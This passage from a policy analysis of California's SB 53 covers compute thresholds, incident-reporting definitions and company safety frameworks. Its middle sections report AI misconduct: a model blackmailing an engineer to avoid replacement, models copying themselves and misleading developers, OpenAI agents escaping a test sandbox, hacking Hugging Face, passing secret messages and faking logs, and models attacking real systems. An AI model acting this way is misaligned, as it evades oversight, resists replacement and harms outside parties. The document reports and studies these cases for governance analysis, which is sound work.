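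Anthropic is still covered if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. Its statement concerns only "most" of the models it released, so others may be larger. In a reply to the forum post, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public clues, says the statement is consistent with higher totals for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic also published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so it evidently considers itself subject to the law.

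According to National Law Review, SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law requires no such report for a model below the compute threshold, however capable the model is. A rival that matched the capabilities of Anthropic's models without ever using more than 10^26 operations to train one would have no duties under the law.

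Companies that build on other companies' models might also fall outside the definition of a frontier developer. The version quoted by the California Department of Technology covers someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. A firm that downloads an open model and adds 3×10^25 operations of its own has probably not done so. SB 1047 would have covered that firm if the original was a covered model and the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. New York's June 2025 bill covered models distilled from a frontier model, which means trained on its outputs, if the compute for them cost more than $5 million.

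Efficiency gains will widen these gaps. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues placed models from many different tests on a single scale of ability and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold a year. If that continues, the compute needed to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today will be:

| Years from now | Calculation | Operations needed |
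|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^26 ÷ 6 | 1.7×10^25 |
| 2 | 10^26 ÷ 36 | 2.8×10^24 |
| 3 | 10^26 ÷ 216 | 4.6×10^23 |

The compute a developer needs would fall below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold after about 15 months, and to less than half a percent of the original amount after three years.

The sixfold figure is an uncertain average, and progress may be slower for some abilities. CNAS, a Washington think tank, has estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. That estimate includes cheaper chips, so the improvement from algorithms alone must be smaller. But even if compute needs only halved each year, matching the 10^26-operation model would take about 1.3×10^25 operations after three years. A fixed threshold will probably become outdated even if progress is slower, though it will take longer.

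The same threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Many of these will be much less capable than the best models of their time. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of training compute have run too high. If so, forecasts based on them may also be too high. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would capture a steadier number, about 14 to 16 new models a year.

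Kaplan's post also casts doubt on how well loss predicts ability, which was the original basis for using compute. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the post's figures for three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Their pretraining losses are almost identical, at about 0.902 to 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. Kaplan attributes the gains to reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts the compute for that stage, so its threshold would capture some of the change, but the scaling-law papers don't show how much ability each extra operation adds.

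### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the fullest case for the threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk and propose it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. In their view, a developer's obligations should then depend on tests of the model itself. They argue that no other measure has all of compute's advantages as a filter. Developers can calculate it before training, they can't easily reduce it without also losing capability, and outsiders can in principle verify it. A compute threshold also spares small developers, who can't afford enough compute to reach it.

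LawAI, a legal think tank, took a similar view in its comments on a draft of Newsom's expert report. It considered compute the best available way to set a clear, measurable threshold, though an imperfect one. It also called updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because otherwise a law may soon stop covering the systems it was meant for.

Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, judged compute thresholds more harshly a year later in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that thresholds as governments have written them are likely to fail. Better data, distillation and extra computation while a model answers questions can all make it more capable without much more training compute. A legal threshold gives companies a reason to pursue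 these methods.

Hooker's objection is strongest where compute is the only test, as in SB 53. It is weaker against Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as a filter, since flagging some harmless models for further testing does little harm. But if the filter misses a dangerous model, nobody tests that model further. After Anthropic's disclosure, missing dangerous models looks like the more serious problem with the 10^26 threshold. The EU's lower threshold and its power to designate smaller models are closer to what Heim and Koessler intended.

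Verification is also harder in practice than the defence suggests. A developer knows how much compute it used, but outsiders have had to estimate it from clues about chips, prices and model size. Nesov's forum reply suggests how large the errors can be. An earlier guess put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3×10^26 operations, but Nesov now thinks some of them took less than 10^26. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report how much compute each model used, so unless the state demands the records, it has to rely on unreviewed company statements to know which models the law covers.

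In June 2026, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposed a lower threshold. The framework recommends covering developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic adds that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. The proposal would probably bring many more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, so it is poor evidence of capture. But Anthropic made the proposal six months before disclosing that most of its 2026 models fell below the existing threshold. Until then, lawmakers who relied on public estimates could not tell how much the difference between the two thresholds mattered.

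## "Catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident"

Training compute determines which developers SB 53 covers, and two other definitions set much of what those developers must do. "Catastrophic risk" covers the dangers that a large developer must assess and plan for, and "critical safety incident" covers the events that any frontier developer must report to the state. New York and Illinois use California's wording to define an incident, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), so any flaw in that wording is now in three laws.

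### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work on, or storage, use or release of, a frontier model will "materially contribute" to large-scale harm. The harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses. A thousand unconnected thefts of $2 million each would probably not count, although the losses would total $2 billion.

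The incident must involve a model doing at least one of these things:

- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The statute doesn't define "expert-level assistance", and its condition about human oversight excludes many cases. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model from Halden, the invented company, to write malicious software, directs every stage of the attack and causes $3 billion of damage. The cyberattack item doesn't apply, because humans supervised the model throughout. It probably would if the gang told the model to pick its own targets and left it alone. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy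 and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed in July, covered both cases because it listed the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack".

The law also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

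The exclusion for public information probably has an academic source. In its September analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) links the definition of catastrophic risk to a recommendation in Newsom's expert report that policymakers consider "marginal risk". The test is whether a model adds to the dangers people already face from older technology such as search engines. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, most of them at universities, set it out in a 2024 paper on openly released models. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the expert report.

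### The numbers came from legislators

Anthropic and OpenAI had both defined large-scale harm before California chose its figures. Anthropic did so in September 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, that December and revised it in April 2025.

| Text | People harmed | Damage | Dangers named |
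|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 | Thousands of deaths (given as an example) | Hundreds of billions of dollars (given as an example) | Misuse, such as for biological weapons; models acting autonomously against their designers' intent |
| SB 1047, June 2024 version | "Mass casualties" | $500 million, for cyberattacks and crimes | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; serious crimes by autonomous models; comparable harms |
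| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | 100 or more | $1 billion | The same four kinds of weapon; crimes by models with limited human intervention |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | The same weapons; conducting or assisting cyberattacks; crimes with limited human intervention; evading control |
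| SB 53 as enacted, and the RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | The same weapons; cyberattacks and crimes without human oversight; evading control |

California's figures clearly didn't come from these companies' frameworks, which set casualty figures at least 20 times higher and damage figures at least 100 times higher. A lower figure brings more risks within the law, so if industry influenced California's figures, it didn't get the higher ones in its own documents.

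The casualty figure looks like the result of legislative bargaining. It fell from 100 to 50 between the July draft and the text of 5 September. The Assembly committee's September analysis lists 13 changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns, including a smaller maximum fine and the removal of the audit requirement. Halving the casualty figure widened the bill, and the analysis does not list or explain this change. One guess is that legislators offered it to the bill's supporters in return for the narrower list of dangers.

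The figures in New York's amended RAISE Act came from California. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor opened negotiations over the act with a text nearly identical to SB 53. The amended act, as the New York State Senate published it, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The figure of 100 is harder to trace because it appears in both New York's bill of June 2025 and California's draft of July. One state's drafters probably followed the other's, or both used a common source.

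### The hazards have several possible sources

The list of dangers resembles the company frameworks more closely than the numerical thresholds do. OpenAI's first framework tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 about two months later. But neither of his bills covered persuasion, and the offences in SB 53 come from criminal law, not from a company framework.

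The weapons category is much older than any AI company. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus future weapons of comparable effect. California's Penal Code has a list of chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological agents, adopted long before anyone proposed regulating AI models. A drafter in Sacramento would have known these categories without reading a safety framework.

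People outside the companies have also long warned about loss of control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to the subject. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, included "rogue AIs" in a 2023 survey of catastrophic risks. The Center's political arm was one of SB 1047's sponsors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), and the committee's analysis of SB 53 quotes Hendrycks. The Center therefore has a closer documented link to the bills than either company's framework does.

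The committee names SB 1047, the EU AI Act and Newsom's expert report as inspirations for SB 53. The EU act's preamble mentions the same kinds of weapon as SB 53, along with offensive cyber capabilities and problems of human control. President Biden's executive order listed weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control in the same order as SB 53. The order's wording on evasion closely matches that of a preprint that company employees helped write. Company ideas could therefore have reached California indirectly. The evidence supports only the grade "similar only" for the safety frameworks themselves.

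Evading control is the newest item on the list. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 did not list it as a critical harm, although its definition of a safety incident covered models acting on their own without a user's request. New York's 2025 bill was similar. Evading control is also the danger for which California legislators received evidence from company documents.

### System cards as evidence of loss of control

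The Assembly committee's staff wrote their analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, days before the bill's final passage. In a passage on loss of control, they write that some AI systems have shown "rudimentary capabilities to evade human oversight". Two of their four examples come from system cards, OpenAI's for GPT-4 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The analysis clearly earns the grade "cited", because it is an official paper that uses company documents to support a claim about what models can do.

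In the GPT-4 example, the model tried to hire a person through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a bot, the model claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. The system card reports this, but the committee left out most of the context.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, ran the test on early versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had given it. The team wanted to know whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without human help. By the team's own account, a researcher operated the web browser for the model because the team had no good tool for letting the model do so. The card presents the exchange as one illustrative example and gives no rate. It also reports that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding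 shutdown in the preliminary tests. The committee's summary omits this result, although these were the abilities that most worried the testers.

In the Claude example, Anthropic's own researchers told Claude Opus 4 that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model "indicated an intent to blackmail the engineer". The company, the engineer and the emails revealing the affair were fictional. The researchers had instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and had deliberately left it only two options, to blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. Anthropic reported that the model strongly preferred ethical methods, such as pleading with managers, when they were available.

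The committee also left out a figure that makes the result more worrying. In one version of the scenario, Claude attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs even though the emails described its replacement as a more capable model that shared Claude's values. Someone reading only the committee's summary could think the blackmail happened once. Not all the omissions exaggerated the danger, but they made it hard to judge how much weight to give either result.

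The committee's staff did say that these behaviours came from research settings, that experts disagree considerably about the risk and that the body of evidence was small. Committee analyses have to cover a whole bill, and a paragraph can't reproduce a system card. But each example needed only one more sentence, on how artificial the setting was.

Neither example fits the bill's clause on deception very well. The clause makes it a reportable incident when a model deceives its *developer* to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. GPT-4 deceived a worker who didn't oversee it, and Claude's blackmail was an open threat. The committee's third example fits better. It comes from a preprint by Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. In one test, a model learned that its developer was about to replace it and overwrote the replacement with what it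 took to be a copy of itself. Some models then misled the developer about what had happened. The most relevant evidence came from outside the companies, although the committee's summary doesn't mention the attempt to mislead. The fourth example, from a magazine article, concerned models that cheated at chess.

The September analysis shows that the committee offered legislators unreviewed company findings as a reason to take loss of control seriously, but the citation doesn't show that the system cards produced the clause. The July draft, two months earlier, already required developers to report this kind of deception. Anthropic had published its card by then, so the card may have influenced the drafters, but Newsom's expert report is at least as plausible a source. The committee quotes the report's warning that capable systems "may develop deceptive behaviors" and get around oversight.

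### What a developer must report

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. All four were broader in July.

| Event | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals model weights without permission | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | Reportable | Reportable, under the narrower definition of catastrophic risk |
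| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Reportable outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | The same, but the incident must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use of the model.

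Under the enacted text, a developer would have no duty to report that a foreign government had stolen the weights of the world's most capable model, unless the theft led to death, injury, or catastrophic harm. Deception is the only category that doesn't require harm, so it is the only one that could give the state an early warning. It is also the only category with an exemption for evaluations.

Exempting evaluations makes sense because developers and outside testers try to provoke deception in order to study it, and a safety team might see it hundreds of times in a week. If each case required a report, the state would receive many uninformative ones and companies would have a reason to test less. The Claude blackmail test is the kind of case the exemption should cover, since its designers wanted to see whether the model would do something extreme. Legislators can reasonably learn about a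 danger from tests and then ask companies to report it when it appears elsewhere, though it is a little odd that they heard about this one mainly through tests whose results no developer would have to report.

The exemption is less clear when a test is designed to elicit one behaviour and the model does something else. This happened repeatedly in 2026.

### The OpenAI case

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how good the models were at hacking, with its usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives the company's account. The models found an unknown flaw in the only link between their isolated environment and the outside. After reaching the internet, they reasoned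 that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and got in using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. No one had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so whether the hack had to be reported depended on the deception clause.

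KQED reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena of LawAI think the exemption arguably doesn't apply, because the test was designed to elicit hacking on a set task, not an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, and a hacking test isn't designed to elicit that. On KQED's reading, any test could exempt whatever a model did during it.

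The case for reporting has other weak points, though. In July, Arnold and Llerena noted that deception is notoriously hard to define and that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought a materially increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest thing to show, because the incident was so far from mass injury or enormous damage.

The evidence of deception became stronger after the hearing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. According to Mission Local, they found that OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks very much like a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring. This finding was not yet public when the official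 said the incident fell short of the threshold.

One could also argue that the incident did demonstrate increased catastrophic risk. The models carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on SB 53's list of dangerous conduct. The only missing element was the scale of harm, and whether the conduct is enough without it depends on how a court would read "demonstrates". Whether OpenAI had to report the incident is therefore open to reasonable dispute, and a reporting duty this unclear is a poor way to get information quickly.

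### The Anthropic cases

Other disclosures soon followed OpenAI's. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests. It later found a fourth case, from January, and examined the incidents in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

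All the tests came from the same outside partner. Each prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it realised they were real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems after failing to abort its task.

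Anthropic found no attempt to conceal these actions or evade oversight. If that is right, the deception clause doesn't apply. The other categories don't apply either, because there were no reported injuries or catastrophic damage. The exemption for evaluations would then be irrelevant.

Mythos 5 kept stating in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic's researchers edited the transcript to make the evidence clearer, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Studies of its internal activity weakly suggested that its statements might not match its internal state. The researchers also tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning. It would have missed the incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The statute doesn't make clear whether a model that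 misleads a monitor through biased reasoning has used a "deceptive technique". A person who has talked themselves into a convenient belief might not be lying, even if they mislead everyone who listens.

Anthropic also revised its assessment of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures and largely accepted the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the incidents involved biased reasoning and recklessness, and it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed. A developer with 15 days to decide whether to report would probably have had to rely on something like the July assessment. The January incident was not discovered until August, so a reporting period that starts at discovery can begin months after the incident.

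A more basic problem is that SB 53 requires incident reports only for frontier models and encourages them for others. Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases took less than 10^26 operations to train, as Kaplan disclosed in December. Mythos 5 may well be above that threshold, but Opus 4.7 might not be. If it isn't, Anthropic would have had no duty to report the incident even if the model had killed someone.

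### A different line

For cases like these, a rule based on where a model's actions took effect would be more useful than one based on what the testers meant to elicit. A law could require a report whenever a model acts without authorisation on systems outside its test environment. That would cover OpenAI's case and all four of Anthropic's. It would also cover an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, so a rule about escaping from a test would have missed this incident. The blackmail test would remain exempt because everything in it was fictional.

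Such a rule would be easier to check, since the owners of the affected systems would have their own records. It would also cover some trivial events, but SB 53's reports are so short that reporting them would take little work. It wouldn't catch deception that stays inside the company, so it would have to supplement the existing clause. Arnold and Llerena would go further and have developers report loss of control and model theft even when no harm results, along with unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or security failures.

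The earlier bills came closer to this. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 defined a safety incident to include the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", and New York's June 2025 bill had nearly the same phrase. OpenAI's broken isolation would easily fit that wording. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right, but the 2024 text also required that an incident demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. New York dropped its broader definition when it adopted California's wording.

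Newsom's office told critics that SB 53 allows for updates as threats change. However, the law's required yearly review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not those of catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. In September 2026 the governor ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), and in November his office announced the next steps. The Office of Emergency Services can accept an equivalent or stricter federal reporting scheme in place of California's, but SB 53 gives it no power to change what counts as an incident.

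## Capability thresholds taken from company safety frameworks

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk but leaves each large developer to set its own capability thresholds in its safety framework. California can fine a developer that departs from its framework. AI companies had been writing such thresholds voluntarily for two years before the law passed.

### What a capability threshold measures

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer treats a model as dangerous enough to need further safeguards. Unlike a capability threshold, a compute threshold can be applied without testing the model. A risk threshold is the most harm a developer will accept, usually expressed as a combination of probability and severity.

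Suppose an invented company, Halden, finds that its new model can guide a chemistry graduate through making a nerve agent. The model has crossed a capability threshold, but the risk also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how well safeguards prevent misuse. Halden's analysts guess that five groups a year would try and that the model would raise each group's chance of success from 1 percent to 3 percent. The model then adds 5 × 0.02, or 0.1 expected successful attacks a year. If safeguards stop 95 percent of the misuse, the figure falls to 0.005, or an average of one added attack every 200 years. If Halden lets anyone download the weights, users can remove the safeguards and the figure returns to 0.1, even though the model's capabilities haven't changed.

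Because every number in that calculation is a guess, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use risk estimates to help set their capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

Companies write their capability thresholds in the form "if a model can do X, we will apply safeguard Y". The examples below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as described by Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, and the version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

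| Framework | If a model can... | ...the company will |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, such as filters that block dangerous exchanges and controls against theft of the weights |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), "Critical" level for cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet its Critical standard |
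| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Give people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, which a company body must approve before general release |

None of these thresholds includes a test score, and words such as "significantly" and "severe" leave a lot to the company's judgement. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several safety specialists told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed but thought this could be disputed, because it wasn't clear that the flaws in this attack covered "all severity levels". OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold.

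On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. The same day, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI deserves some credit for applying the label, since it could probably have kept arguing about the wording, but it made the decision alone.

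### From company policy to statute

METR, a non-profit evaluator, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first on 19 September that year. Anthropic sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" with increasingly strict safeguards, and committed to pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready.

The British government took up the idea within weeks. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which it published that October, listed "responsible capability scaling" as its first process, a small variation on METR's "responsible scaling". OpenAI published its own framework in December. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments.

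| Text | Matching provision | Link to company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Stricter safeguards for systems that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared to non-AI baselines" | (the first such framework) |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" | Similar only |
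| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", including "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model" | Similar only |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which may include multiple-tiered thresholds" | Cited (the framework); delegated (the thresholds) |

The Seoul text has the same structure as the company policies but shares none of their distinctive phrases. "Similar only" probably understates the link, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed commitments they had already begun to carry out, and CSIS thinks companies helped negotiate the text.

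The evidence for the EU Code is also indirect. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the think tank GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the EU rules, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but cites no drafting papers. Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups, so at least one drafter must have known the company policies well.

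The Code is stricter than most of those policies in requiring measurable tiers. Microsoft, for example, says in its framework that it uses qualitative thresholds for flexibility. But the Code's requirement for a tier that the model hasn't reached yet resembles early company practice. Anthropic originally committed to writing the tests for each safety level before it built models at that level, but it dropped this commitment in March 2025, four months before the Code introduced a similar requirement for signatories.

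The most detailed comparison is *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, preprint, April 2025). It matches the safety measures in the Code's third draft with passages from the frameworks, model cards and other documents of more than a dozen companies. For most measures, the researchers found relevant passages from at least five companies. They did not judge whether any company complied with the draft.

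Their report shows that much of the draft had precedents in industry, but not that the drafters copied them. The researchers began with the Code and looked for company text that resembled it, which tends to produce matches. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft may also have drawn on the Code's first draft when writing their own frameworks. They published those in February 2025, three months after the first draft came out.

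SB 53 has the best-documented link to company frameworks. In the statute's findings, legislators note that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. They name no company, but they describe company documents as existing practice, which is enough to count as "cited". Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow".

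The rules have since begun to shape company documents. METR (2025) offers companies a template framework based primarily on the EU Code and secondarily on existing company policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, uses California's figures for catastrophic harm. It also covers harmful manipulation, which version 2 of the Preparedness Framework did not track. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and publishes no tiers for it, although the Code asks signatories for tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The document is only a public summary of what OpenAI prepares under the Code, so the full version may contain tiers for manipulation.

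### How delegation works

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the thresholds in their published frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, report that each violation can carry a fine of up to $1 million, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. For a company just above the law's $500 million revenue cutoff, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

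No official approves the thresholds, so a company can change its legal duty by editing its framework. Suppose Halden's framework commits it to withhold any model that passes three of its five hacking tests. Releasing a model that passes three would break the law, but Halden could release it lawfully by first changing "three" to "four" in the framework.

The main check on such changes is the rule that a company must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The 30 days appear to start when the company makes the change, so Halden could revise its threshold on 1 March, release the model on 10 March and publish its reasons on 31 March.

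Anthropic and OpenAI have also separated their legal frameworks from their better-known policies. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced the Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes but called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

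OpenAI makes different promises in its two documents. The legal document repeats the Critical threshold for cybersecurity almost word for word, under the name "Tier 3", but leaves out the explicit promise to halt development. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, and allows continued development and internal use if the risk is acceptable. OpenAI also writes that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", so a lawyer could argue that the promise to halt still counts. But OpenAI identifies only the newer document as its framework under the California law.

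The legal documents do cover more hazards. Anthropic assesses cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear weapons, and harmful manipulation under its compliance framework, but its current Responsible Scaling Policy has no thresholds for any of these. Still, if a state can fine a company for breaking only one of the two documents, the company has good reason to put its most demanding promises in the one that carries no fine.

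### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, the best-documented revision since SB 53 took effect. Under the old version, a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

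Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Two weeks later, the new policy removed AI R&D-4 and kept only a much higher threshold for automated research.

The rewrite also removed language implying that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It moved the strongest security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing model weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that a developer who paused alone would let less careful rivals set the pace. Williams and Freund report a second reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because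 crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more positively. They thought it was better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises the company wouldn't fulfill. They also valued the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses its overall risk every three to six months and covers some models it uses only internally. But they worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

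The remaining threshold has been hard to define. The February text referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which readers could take to mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant faster progress. In an example from its current policy, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9-fold (3 × 3). Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 81-fold (9 × 9).

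In July, Anthropic added that the threshold isn't met if AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress slow down. A separate test still applies if models could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic says it made the clarification because the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement. That is reasonable, but AI could now do a large share of the company's research without crossing the threshold.

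The February rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy did not itself change Anthropic's duties under SB 53, because the company's legal framework is a separate document. If the policy had been the legal framework, Anthropic would have had until 26 March to publish the new text and its reasons, and California could not have rejected those reasons or kept the old threshold in force. Anthropic published both on the day of the change. Its policy commits it to publish every new version by the date it takes effect, which is stricter than the statute.

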